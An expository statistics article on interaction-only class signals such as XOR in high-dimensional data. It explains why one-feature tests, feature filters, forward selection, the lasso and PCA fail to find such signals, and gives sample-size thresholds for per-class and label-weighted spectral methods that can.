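# Class differences carried only by feature interactions: why marginal tests, PCA and classifiers miss them in high dimension

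## A class difference that exists only in a pair of features

An interaction-only signal is a difference between two classes that appears in the joint distribution of two or more features but not in the distribution of any single feature. In an ordinary classification problem, an analyst has n samples, each with d measured features and one of two class labels, and wants to know whether the classes differ, in which features, and how to label new samples. Gene expression studies are a standard case. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes data with 6,000 to 60,000 genes per patient and usually fewer than 100 patients. With so many genes, an analyst may score each one separately, drop the low scorers, and only then fit a more elaborate model. If the signal is interaction-only, the genes that carry it score no better than the rest, so the analyst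 discards them in the first step.

### The running example

The simplest signal of this kind needs two binary features. Let each of the d features be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The label y equals x₁x₂ with probability (1+ρ)/2 and −x₁x₂ otherwise. When ρ is positive, samples whose first two features agree are mostly in class +1, and the rest are mostly in class −1. The other d − 2 features don't affect the label. The signal strength ρ is the correlation between y and x₁x₂. The label has no noise at ρ = 1 and is independent of the features at ρ = 0. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies the noise-free case with the sign reversed, y = −x₁x₂, which only swaps the names of the classes.

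| x₁ | x₂ | Share of all samples | Chance that y = +1 | Share of class +1 | Share of class −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | (1+ρ)/2 | (1+ρ)/4 | (1−ρ)/4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | (1−ρ)/2 | (1−ρ)/4 | (1+ρ)/4 |
| −1 | +1 | 1/4 | (1−ρ)/2 | (1−ρ)/4 | (1+ρ)/4 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/4 | (1+ρ)/2 | (1+ρ)/4 | (1−ρ)/4 |

The probability that x₁ is +1 within class +1 is the sum of the top two entries in the fifth column, (1+ρ)/4 + (1−ρ)/4, which is 1/2 for any ρ. The same sum for class −1 is also 1/2, as are the sums for x₂. With ρ = 0.6, for example, the four cells hold 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent of class +1 and 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent of class −1, but each feature is +1 in half of each class. More samples would not help a one-feature comparison, because each feature has the same distribution in both classes.

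Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures, in bits, how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, and Guyon and Elisseeff list it among the common scores for ranking features one at a time:

I = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

For x₁ alone, each combination of feature value and label has probability 1/4, which equals the product of their separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2. Every logarithm in the mutual information is therefore zero, and x₁ carries 0 bits about the label. The pair (x₁, x₂) carries 1 − H((1+ρ)/2) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a biased coin. This is 1 bit at ρ = 1, about 0.28 bits at ρ = 0.6 and about 0.03 bits at ρ = 0.2. The best possible classifier uses both features and misclassifies a fraction (1−ρ)/2 of new cases, which is 0, 20 and 40 per cent at these three values of ρ.

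Feature 1 belongs to the informative pair, but paired with feature 3 it carries 0 bits about the class, the same as two features picked at random. With d = 1,000, only one of the 499,500 pairs is informative, and testing a pair with one correct feature gives no sign that the search is close.

Linear methods do not solve this problem. *Approaches to working in high-dimensional data spaces* (Wang, Miller and Clarke, 2008) describes the noisy version as one where neither the two features nor their linear combinations have any discriminating power. This is exactly right for correlation: y has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the features, and a logistic regression on unlimited data would give every feature a weight of zero. The claim is slightly too strong for accuracy, because at ρ = 1 the rule "class +1 when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" cuts off one corner of the square and classifies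 three of the four cells correctly. But using such a rule requires knowing which two features to add, and no single-feature statistic identifies them.

### Where the example comes from

The rule behind the table is exclusive-or (XOR), which means one or the other but not both. In the ±1 coding, x₁x₂ = −1 exactly when one feature is +1 and the other is −1. The study of XOR in learning machines goes back to Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers already knew that it would learn any discrimination that some setting of its weights could express, and Minsky and Papert asked which discriminations those were.

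Minsky and Papert's argument for two features is a proof by contradiction. Code the features as 0 and 1, and suppose that αx₁ + βx₂ > θ holds exactly when they agree. The case (0, 0) requires θ < 0. The two cases where the features disagree require α ≤ θ and β ≤ θ, so α + β ≤ 2θ, which is less than θ because θ is negative. But the case (1, 1) requires α + β > θ, which is a contradiction. Minsky and Papert also proved that computing parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on, requires at least one measurement that depends on all the inputs.

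That result concerns what a machine can express, and a network with a few hidden units can express XOR. Guyon and Elisseeff described a different, statistical version of the problem for feature selection. They placed four Gaussian clumps at the corners of a square and labelled them by the XOR rule. The two classes overlap completely when projected onto either axis, but they separate easily in the plane. Guyon and Elisseeff concluded that "two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together", though in high dimension the hard part is finding those two variables.

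### The Gaussian version

Most measurements are not binary, so a continuous version of the example is useful. Suppose each feature, taken alone, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Features 3 to d are independent in both classes. The classes differ only in the correlation between features 1 and 2, which is +r in class +1 and −r in class −1. On a scatter plot of these two features, the classes form two ellipses that cross at the origin, one tilted up and the other down. With gene expression data, this would mean that two genes rise together in one kind of tissue, while in the other kind one rises as its partner falls.

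The logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities is 2r·x₁x₂/(1−r²), so the best rule is to classify by the sign of x₁x₂, as in the binary case. Its error rate is arccos(r)/π, about 30 per cent at r = 0.6 and 14 per cent at r = 0.9. This is worse than in the binary example at the same r, because samples close to either axis are almost equally likely under both classes. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to each class, has exactly the right form for the Gaussian version. Arevalillo and Navarro (2011) used it to search for gene pairs in *A new method for identifying bivariate differential expression*.

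In the Gaussian version, whether any single feature differs between the classes depends on the choice of axes. If we replace features 1 and 2 with their scaled sum and difference, the sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, has variance 1 + r in class +1 and 1 − r in class −1. Someone who measured this sum could find the class difference with one variable, but nobody knows in advance which sum to measure.

### A ring is not the same problem

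A curved class boundary in two features can be much easier than XOR, even though the difficulty can look the same. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) compare XOR with a ring in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*. Features in both data sets are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A sample in the ring data is positive when its distance from the centre (0.5, 0.5) is within 0.1151 of 0.35. A sample in the XOR data is positive when it lies in the upper left or lower right quarter of the square.

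By symmetry, each ring feature has the same mean in both classes, so comparing means finds nothing. The distributions still differ in shape. The ring's outer radius is about 0.465, so a sample with x₁ below 0.03 is never positive. The chance of a positive label is about 46 per cent at x₁ = 0.5 and about 80 per cent where the vertical line through x₁ just touches the ring's inner edge. A one-feature method that can detect any change of shape will find this difference. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023), which used an earlier version of the benchmark, reported that one-feature mutual information ranked the two ring features highest at every size tested, up to 2,048 features with 1,000 samples. No one-feature method can work for XOR, even one that detects any change of shape.

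This distinction is easy to miss in the literature. Arevalillo and Navarro use the name "weak marginal/strong bivariate" for XOR, a circular pattern, and a pattern in which the class means are (0, 0) and (−1, 1), although single features differ between the classes in the last two. Passemiers and colleagues expect most features in real data to behave like those of the ring, since a feature rarely has exactly the same distribution in two classes.

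### Main effects, irrelevant features and order

A main effect is a difference between the classes in the distribution of a single feature. The difference may be in the mean, variance or shape, so the ring has main effects and the running example has none. The signal features are the few that jointly determine the class, here features 1 and 2. An irrelevant feature is independent of both the class and the signal features. Ruan and Liu make the same distinction in *Nonparametric Interaction Search, Quick and Easy*, where they define the signal variables as the smallest set that contains all the information about the label and is independent of all other variables.

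The reference to sets in these definitions matters. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) pointed out in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* that an older definition, under which a feature is relevant if its value changes the probability of the label, misses every feature in a parity problem. They proposed testing whether removing a feature from the full set changes the conditional probability of the label. Features 1 and 2 pass that test. A feature with a duplicate fails it even when it is useful, because the duplicate can stand in for it, so they added a second, weaker grade of relevance for such features. The features in the running example are independent, so none has a duplicate.

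The order of an interaction, k, is the smallest number of features that an analyst must examine together to see any class difference. The running example has order 2. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) uses the general form, a parity of k features among many irrelevant ones, for which models of fewer than k features have no discriminating power. Minsky and Papert defined "order" differently, as the smallest number m for which a weighted sum of measurements, each using at most m inputs, can compute the rule exactly. The two numbers are equal for parity. They differ for a rule such as "x₁ and (x₂ XOR x₃)", which has a clear main effect in x₁ but which no weighted sum of single features can compute.

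When a rule is of that mixed kind, a search can start with a single feature. Ruan and Liu call an interaction hierarchical when one feature depends on the label by itself and the other depends on the label once the first is known. A method can then find the features in sequence. In the running example, neither feature depends on the label by itself, so such a method has no first feature to find.

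### Detection, selection and prediction

Detection means showing that the classes differ at all. This is a two-sample test of the null hypothesis that both classes have the same joint distribution. Selection means identifying the signal features, and prediction means labelling new cases better than chance.

Detecting a class difference, identifying the pair of features that carries it and classifying new cases are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others. A test on all d features at once can reject the null hypothesis without showing which pair is responsible. An analyst who has identified the right pair at ρ = 0.1 will still mislabel 45 per cent of new cases. A classifier can also beat chance by pooling weak evidence from thousands of pairs without identifying any of them. Wang and colleagues warn against treating marker discovery and classification in cancer as one problem,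 because if two markers are perfectly correlated, a classifier needs only one of them, while a biologist wants to know about both.

### The label-weighted second-moment matrix

Nearly everything that n samples reveal about a pairwise signal of this kind fits into one d-by-d table, M, with entries

Mⱼₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ xᵢₖ

where i runs over the samples. To compute an entry, multiply features j and k in each sample, reverse the sign for samples in class −1, and average. When the classes have equal size, M is half the difference between the two classes' tables of average products.

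With unlimited data, M₁₂ and M₂₁ equal ρ in the binary example and r in the Gaussian one, and every other entry is zero. With n samples, the off-diagonal entries for irrelevant pairs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, about 0.03 for n = 1,000. In the binary example, the square of ±1 is always 1, so each diagonal entry is the average label and doesn't help identify the relevant pair.

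Most methods that can find the pair use M, each in a different way. A test of every pair looks for the largest entry of M. A spectral method looks for the directions that M stretches most, which with unlimited data are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with eigenvalues ρ and −ρ. The simplest classifier with a quadratic kernel, meaning a linear rule on all products of two features, scores a new case x by the sum of Mⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k, which adds the noise of every irrelevant entry to the one signal. A small neural network starts training, roughly, by multiplying each hidden unit's weights by M. A t-test, by contrast, uses only the averages of y·xⱼ, and principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, uses the averages of xⱼxₖ without the label. In the running example, the averages of y·xⱼ tend to zero as n grows, and so do the averages of xⱼxₖ for every pair of distinct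 features, including the pair that determines the class.

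## Why tests of one feature at a time find nothing

Scoring features one at a time is the usual first step when there are many of them. Li, Chen and Tong (2021), in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking*, list the Pearson correlation, the two-sample t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test as the most widely used scores. They attribute the approach's popularity to training, convention and scientists' wish for results that are easy to plot and explain. Guyon and Elisseeff also suggest a statistical advantage, which is that the number of samples needed may grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. That holds for features with main effects, but when the classes differ only through interactions, scoring features one at a time cannot detect the difference with any number of samples.

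### The scores of the signal features are noise

In the running example, the x₁ column and the label column behave like two unrelated series of fair coin flips, and so do the x₃ column and the label column. A one-feature score depends only on the feature's own column and the labels, so it has the same distribution for feature 1 as for feature 3, at any n and any ρ. *MINERVA* (2025) states as a general lemma that if the label is independent of each feature, every method that scores features one at a time must fail.

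The t-test divides the difference between the two class means by its standard error. For a feature whose correlation with the label is c, the t-value from n samples is about c√n plus noise with standard deviation 1. If c = 0.2, the t-value is about 2 at 100 samples and 20 at 10,000. Feature 1 has c = 0, so its t-value is roughly a standard normal draw at both sample sizes and exceeds the usual 5 per cent threshold of 1.96 in size in about 5 per cent of data sets. Among 1,000 features, the largest t-value is typically around 3.4 in size, and it belongs to an irrelevant feature 998 times in 1,000.

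The chi-squared test compares the counts in the two-by-two table of x₁ and y with the counts expected under independence. Its statistic equals n times the squared sample correlation. For feature 1, the statistic averages about 1 however large n is, just as it does for an irrelevant feature.

The mutual information between x₁ and the class is zero in the population, but an estimate from counts is never negative, so it averages slightly more than zero. This average is about 1/(2n ln 2) bits, or 0.0007 bits at n = 1,000. More samples shrink the estimates for signal and irrelevant features at the same rate, so the ranking of features stays random.

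In *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining*, Urbanowicz, Olson and colleagues (2017) simulated genetic data in which two of 20 DNA variants determined the class only jointly, with varying noise and 200 to 1,600 samples. The chi-squared test, mutual information and the ANOVA F-test, which for two classes is the square of the t-test, all did about as well as shuffling the features at random. Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, used 100 or more features and found that mutual information gave the signal features an average rank of 49.6 on a scale from 1 to 100, against 51.2 for random shuffling. In the same study, when a single feature had a main effect, mutual information ranked it first among 100,000 features in all 30 simulated data sets, with 1,600 samples.

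### What a filter costs

Suppose an analyst scores 1,000 features, keeps the best 50 and trains a classifier on those. Each of the two signal features has a 5 per cent chance of being kept. The chance that both are kept depends on whether their scores are related.

Let the score be the size of the average of y·xⱼ. At ρ = 1, y = x₁x₂, so y·x₁ equals x₂ and y·x₂ equals x₁. Feature 1's score is therefore just the average of the second column, and feature 2's score is the average of the first. The columns are independent, so the scores are too, and random label noise does not change this. All 1,000 scores are independent draws from one distribution, which makes every ranking equally likely:

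P(both survive) = (50 · 49) / (1000 · 999) ≈ 0.25%

In another 9.5 per cent of data sets, one signal feature survives without the other and is useless alone. So in 99.75 per cent of data sets the classifier receives 50 features that are jointly independent of the label, and no classifier, however flexible, can do better than chance on them.

Loosening the filter helps only slowly, because the chance of keeping both features of the pair is roughly the square of the fraction kept. Keeping half the features preserves the pair a quarter of the time. The analyst must keep 708 of the 1,000 features for a 50 per cent chance and 975 for a 95 per cent chance, when the filter removes only 25. Cutting 60,000 genes to 3,000 again gives a 0.25 per cent chance.

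The odds are worse if other features have main effects. If 30 such features reliably take 30 of the 50 places, only 20 remain for the pair and 968 irrelevant features, and the chance that both members of the pair are kept falls to about 0.04 per cent. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) argues more generally that a top-k ranking by single-feature association gives both features vanishing priority before they are evaluated jointly. Arevalillo and Navarro instead recommend using the filter to set aside the features with strong main effects, then searching the rest for pairs.

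### Forward selection and the lasso

Forward selection also fails, even though it judges each feature together with those already chosen. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. The first step therefore ranks features one at a time, and if it picks an irrelevant feature, the second step is no better informed. Each choice is down to chance until one of the two signal features is added. With 1,000 features, that takes about 334 steps on average, and by then there are far too many combinations of the chosen features for any data set to show what the other signal feature would add.

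*A simple measure of conditional dependence* (2019) makes the required condition explicit. It introduces FOCI, a forward-selection method that assumes no particular model. Let Q(S) measure how well a set of features S predicts the label, and let δ be the largest number such that every set lacking some relevant information can gain at least δ from one more feature. If δ is positive, then under some regularity conditions FOCI finds a sufficient set of features with probability at least

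1 − L₁ d^(L₂) e^(−L₃n)

where the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ depend on δ but not on d or n. So n need only be large compared with log d. In the running example the empty set lacks all the information and no single feature adds any, so δ = 0 and the guarantee disappears. *A new measure of dependence* (2025) proposes a successor, FORD, whose guarantee also requires a positive δ.

Only the first feature is hard to find. In one of the 2019 paper's simulations, the outcome is the fractional part of x₁ + x₂, a continuous analogue of XOR, with both features uniform between 0 and 1. With 1,000 samples, the estimated dependence on x₂ alone was between −0.07 and 0.07 in about 95 per cent of runs, where 0 means independence and 1 means the outcome is a function of the feature. Once x₁ was known, the estimate rose to between 0.88 and 0.94.

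FOCI can detect a feature that changes only the spread of a continuous outcome. In another simulation, the outcome was x₁x₂ + sin(x₁x₃), with 1,000 normally distributed features, and it spread more widely when x₁ was far from zero. FOCI could detect this from x₁ alone, and it found the right three features more than 90 per cent of the time with 2,000 samples. Ordinary forward stepwise regression and the lasso essentially never did. The spread of a two-class label can't change in this way while the probability of class +1 stays fixed, because that probability determines the label's whole distribution. However, *MINERVA* reports that FOCI chose exactly the right two features out of 30 with 50,000 samples. If the label really was independent of each feature, as the lemma assumes, FOCI had a 2 in 30 chance of picking a correct feature first.

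The lasso fits a linear model with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. When the penalty is high, all the weights are zero. As the penalty falls, the feature with the largest average of y·xⱼ enters first, so the lasso also begins with the one-feature ranking. Later features enter according to their correlation with the part of the label the model has not yet explained. For x₁ and x₂, that correlation is zero apart from sampling noise.

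Some methods designed for interactions have the same weakness. *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Data with Interaction Effects* (2018) tested iFORM, a forward-selection method for interactions, and found that it needed main effects to find any meaningful interaction. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (2016) guarantees that its screening step keeps the important features, but only if each has some minimum marginal correlation.

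A linear model can detect interactions between pairs of features if their products are added as extra columns. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend this to anyone who suspects that features depend on one another, as far as computing resources allow. It adds one column for every pair of features, so the correction for multiple testing must be correspondingly stricter.

### A small imbalance gives the signal away

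All of this depends on an exact cancellation. Suppose x₂ is +1 with probability q instead of 1/2, while x₁ stays balanced. Then the correlation between x₁ and the label is

E[y·x₁] = ρ · E[x₂] = ρ(2q − 1)

which is 0.2ρ at q = 0.6. At ρ = 1 the label matches x₁ whenever x₂ = +1, so it now matches x₁ 60 per cent of the time. Feature 2, the unbalanced one, is still invisible, because its correlation with the label depends on the balance of x₁. If the ±1 values come from cutting a continuous measurement in two, q = 0.6 means that the cut is at the 40th percentile and not at the median.

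To find feature 1 among 1,000, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent error rate by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.00005, which requires a statistic larger than 4.06 in size. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the expected statistic must be about 4.06 + 0.84 = 4.90. It is 0.2ρ√n, so

n ≈ (4.90 / 0.2ρ)² ≈ 600/ρ²

The same calculation works for other values of q, with 2q − 1 in place of 0.2. The sample sizes in the table are rounded.

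| q | Correlation of x₁ with the label | n at ρ = 1 | n at ρ = 0.6 | n at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | never | never | never |
| 0.51 | 0.02ρ | 60,000 | 167,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.10ρ | 2,400 | 6,700 | 60,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.20ρ | 600 | 1,700 | 15,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.50ρ | 100 | 270 | 2,400 |

So even a slight imbalance can produce differences in single features, but a typical gene expression study has too few samples to detect such differences when they are small. With 100 patients, an imbalance of 60 to 40 is far too small to make the signal detectable.

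Once a test has found feature 1, a second round of one-feature tests among samples with x₁ = +1 will usually find feature 2, because the correlation between y and x₂ in that group is close to ρ. The imbalance has turned the pair into a hierarchical interaction, and δ is now positive. A lasso without product terms would still give a weight to x₁ but not to x₂. In the 2019 paper's simulation of x₁x₂ + x₁ − x₃ plus noise, linear methods generally found x₁ and x₃ but almost never x₂.

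Whether a test of one feature finds anything depends as much on the form of the rule as on the balance of the features. Ten yes-or-no rules use both of two binary features. Eight are versions of AND, in which one combination of values gets a different answer from the other three. Only the other two, XOR and its negation, have no main effects when the features are balanced. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) calculates that each input of an AND rule carries 0.311 bits about the output by itself. Each input has a correlation of 0.58 with the label, so the same Bonferroni-corrected test would find it with about 70 samples.

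Unbalanced features can also hide a signal completely if the class probabilities compensate for the imbalance. Urbanowicz et al. and Kazemi-Nia et al. used a dedicated program, GAMETES, to simulate genetic interactions without main effects. Kazemi-Nia et al. focused on these "pure" interactions because "impure" ones have small main effects that make them easier to detect.

### Why the right one-feature test finds a ring

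A t-test also misses the ring-shaped signal from the first section, but a test that compares the whole distribution of x₁ between the two classes, not just the mean, can find it.

One way to detect a ring feature is to cut x₁ into 20 equal bins and run a chi-squared test on the table of bins against classes. The statistic averages 19 for an irrelevant feature and around 160 for a ring feature with 1,000 samples. The threshold is about 53 after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 features, and roughly 300 samples are enough for an 80 per cent chance of exceeding it. A simpler way is to replace x₁ with its squared distance from the centre, (x₁ − 0.5)², and use a t-test, because the ring shifts the mean of this new feature.

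Neither method helps with XOR, because when x₁ is independent of the label, so are its square and its bin number. Passemiers and colleagues tested feature-selection methods on both problems, with 1,000 samples and between 2 and 2,048 features, and measured the percentage of the two signal features that each method ranked in its top two. Mutual information averaged 92.6 per cent on the ring and 18.2 per cent on XOR. A random ranking would also average 18.2 per cent over those feature counts. mRMR, a form of forward selection that rewards each feature's own information about the label and penalises overlap with features already chosen, scored 100 per cent on the ring and 11.4 per cent on XOR.

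## Why principal component analysis finds nothing, and when a per-class version succeeds

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with weighted sums of them. The first sum has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with those before it. The weights are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the d-by-d table of variances and covariances, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the matching sum. Unlike one-feature scores, PCA uses all the features together, but it ignores the class labels, and in the running example the features have no structure without them.

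### Every direction has the same variance

Each feature in the running example has variance 1, and the features are independent. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any weights whose squares add up to 1,

Var(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d) = w₁² + … + w_d² = 1

The direction x₁ + x₂ has the same variance as every other direction, so PCA does not single it out. The same is true in the Gaussian version, because the class correlations of +r and −r average to zero when equal-sized classes are pooled.

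In the binary example, clustering and every other method that ignores the labels must fail too. Without the labels, the features are independent coin flips at any ρ, so data with ρ = 1 cannot be distinguished from data with ρ = 0. Pooled Gaussian data keep some of the signal, because the squares of x₁ and x₂ have correlation r², but the covariance matrix does not show it.

### What a finite sample shows

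With a finite sample, the eigenvalues are not all equal to 1. When n and d are both large, they spread over the interval

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors of High-dimensional Generalized Spiked Covariance* (2024) notes that it holds under fairly general conditions on the variables. It therefore covers binary features as well as Gaussian ones. With d = 1,000 and n = 4,000, the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25, so the first component seems to have nine times the variance of the last, although the true variances are equal.

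The spread is much wider when a study has fewer samples than features. With 100 samples and 1,000 features, about 900 eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 4.7 and 17.3. An analyst could easily mistake a component with 17 times a typical feature's variance for a discovery.

The leading component is a random direction. Its squared weights add up to 1, and the d features are interchangeable without the labels, so each has an expected squared weight of 1/d. The component's expected squared overlap with the plane of features 1 and 2 (the share of its squared length in that plane) is therefore 2/d, or 0.002 at d = 1,000.

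Suppose an analyst keeps the first 50 of 1,000 components and trains a classifier on them. These components retain about 5 per cent of the variance of each signal feature, mixed with the irrelevant features, whereas a one-feature filter that keeps 50 features usually discards both signal features. The strongest correlation that any quadratic function of the components can have with the label falls from ρ to about 0.05ρ. Even at ρ = 1, the best classifier on these components would mislabel about 48 per cent of new cases.

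Even if PCA found the right plane, the classes would not be linearly separable. If the first component were (x₁ + x₂)/√2, it would take the values −√2, 0 and √2. At ρ = 1, class +1 would occupy the two outer values and class −1 the middle one. The classes would still have the same mean score on this component, but a scatter plot of the plane, coloured by class, would show the pattern.

### Plots based on distances

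Many analysts explore data with t-SNE or UMAP, which plot each sample as a point on a plane and try to keep samples that are close in the full feature space close together. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) says such methods are widely used in research and industry, but that practitioners lack clear guidance. Both methods start from the distances between samples, and analysts often run PCA first to shorten the computation.

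In the running example, the squared distance between two samples is four times the number of features on which they differ. With 1,000 features, it averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 63. The two signal features contribute 0, 4 or 8, averaging 4 whether or not the samples belong to the same class. Running PCA first does not help, because it discards the signal features and the irrelevant features in the same proportion.

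Distances between points can fail to reveal even a difference in class means. In *Discovering a sparse set of pairwise discriminating features in high dimensional data*, Melton and Ramanathan (2019) simulated 1,400 points from seven Gaussian clusters that differed only in 21 features, one for each pair of clusters. As they added uninformative features, the clusters merged in plots made with PCA, UMAP and independent component analysis, which looks for non-Gaussian directions. With 840 uninformative features, a tree built from the distances between points showed no sign of seven groups.

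Their explanation is that the correlation between distances in the full space and in the informative subspace is roughly the square root of the fraction of features that are informative. This correlation is about 0.16 when one feature in 40 is informative, and about 0.04 when two in 1,000 are.

Sparse K-means, which learns a weight for each feature while it forms clusters, did recover both the clusters and the informative features in this simulation, although the user must supply the number of clusters. Melton and Ramanathan's own method also worked. It clusters random subsets of the data many times and counts how often each feature separates two of the proposed clusters. Both methods rely on each informative feature separating some pair of clusters by itself. No feature in the running example does this, so neither method would find the signal there.

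### Running PCA on one class at a time

The signal appears in the covariance when it is computed separately for each class. In the Gaussian version, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has variance 1 + r in class +1 and 1 − r in class −1. These variances are swapped for (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and every direction among the irrelevant features has variance 1. The binary example has the same covariance matrices, with ρ in place of r. With enough data, PCA on class +1 alone will therefore return x₁ + x₂ as its first component, and PCA on class −1 will return x₁ − x₂.

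The difficulty is that PCA searches all directions at once. With 1,000 features and 2,000 samples in the class, chance alone produces sample variances of up to 2.9, far above a true variance of 1.5. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when a true direction emerges from this noise. If the class has m samples and all but a few true eigenvalues equal 1, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only when some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/m). For an eigenvalue of 1 + r, the condition is

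m > d/r²

Baik and colleagues proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that the threshold is the same for real-valued data. Baik and Silverstein later studied non-Gaussian data, according to *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009).

Below the threshold, the leading component contains essentially nothing of the true direction. Above it, the squared overlap rises gradually. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) gives a formula due to Paul, which for this signal, with c = d/m, is

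squared overlap = (r² − c) / (r² + cr)

The table applies these results to d = 1,000 and r = 0.5, where the true variance along x₁ + x₂ is 1.5.

| Samples in the class | Upper edge of the noise | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap with x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 0.86 |

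The largest eigenvalue overstates the true variance in every row. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) follows Johnstone and Paul in calling these effects eigenvalue spreading, eigenvalue bias and eigenvector inconsistency. Eigenvector inconsistency means that the leading component does not converge to the true direction when d grows in proportion to the number of samples. According to *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, it converges only if the ratio of features to samples goes to zero.

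Since r cannot exceed 1, a single correlated pair can emerge only if the class has more samples than features. Per-class PCA therefore cannot find one pair in a study of 6,000 genes and 100 patients. It needs fewer samples when many features vary together. If g features all have correlation r with one another in one class, the largest eigenvalue in that class is 1 + (g − 1)r. For 21 genes with correlations of 0.5, this eigenvalue is 11, and about 60 samples in the class are enough for it to emerge among 6,000 genes.

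The threshold also applies to pooled PCA when the pooled covariance contains a signal. Suppose 60 per cent of the samples come from class +1. The class correlations of +r and −r no longer cancel, and the pooled correlation between features 1 and 2 is 0.2r. PCA would then need 25d/r² samples to find the plane of these two features, or 100,000 at d = 1,000 and r = 0.5.

Pooled PCA usually finds a difference in class means much more easily. In *Noise Accumulation in High Dimensional Classification and Total Signal Index*, Elman, Minnier and colleagues (2020) simulated two classes of 100 samples each and plotted the first two components. The classes stayed apart even with 5,000 features when ten of those features differed by three standard deviations, but only with fewer than 1,000 features when the same ten differed by one.

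These results fit the threshold. With two equal classes, a difference in means adds a quarter of its squared length to the variance along the line between the means. The added variance is 22.5 for the larger shift and 2.5 for the smaller one. With 200 samples in total, the smaller shift disappears completely at about 1,250 features, and the classes become hard to tell apart by eye at somewhat fewer. The larger shift would remain detectable up to about 100,000 features.

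### The leading eigenvector of M

Per-class PCA uses only half the data at a time. The label-weighted second-moment matrix M combines both classes and reverses the sign for class −1, so the two opposite correlations add together. With unlimited data, M's only non-zero eigenvalues are ρ and −ρ.

With n samples, the entries for irrelevant pairs are noise of size 1/√n. When n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues of a symmetric table of such noise fill the interval from −2√(d/n) to 2√(d/n). Adding a signal of size ρ produces a separate eigenvalue, at about ρ + d/(nρ), once ρ exceeds √(d/n). The threshold is therefore about

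n = d/ρ²

At d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, this is 4,000 samples in total, compared with 4,000 in each class for per-class PCA. The noise eigenvalues there reach about 1, twice the signal's eigenvalue. The signal can still emerge because the noise also raises the signal's eigenvalue.

This calculation is only approximate when n is a small multiple of d. In *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) proved an exact result for Gaussian features. They considered all methods that weight each sample's table of products according to its label, average the tables and take the leading eigenvector. For a pairwise signal of strength ρ below 1, the smallest sample size at which any such method can work is exactly d/ρ².

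M itself, with weights of +1 and −1, does slightly worse. Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025), in *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, trace this kind of method to a 1992 paper by Li and give a formula for the threshold under any choice of weights. At ρ = 0.5, their formula gives a threshold of 4,570 samples for M. The best way to find x₁ + x₂ is to weight each sample in class −1 three times as heavily as one in class +1, because x₁ + x₂ varies least in class −1. Swapping the two weights is best for finding x₁ − x₂.

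| Signal strength ρ | Per-class PCA, both classes together | M | M with the best class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,470 | 1,570 | 1,230 |
| 0.6 | 5,560 | 3,270 | 2,780 |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 4,570 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 50,000 | 25,900 | 25,000 |

All the sample sizes in the table are for d = 1,000 and increase in proportion to d.

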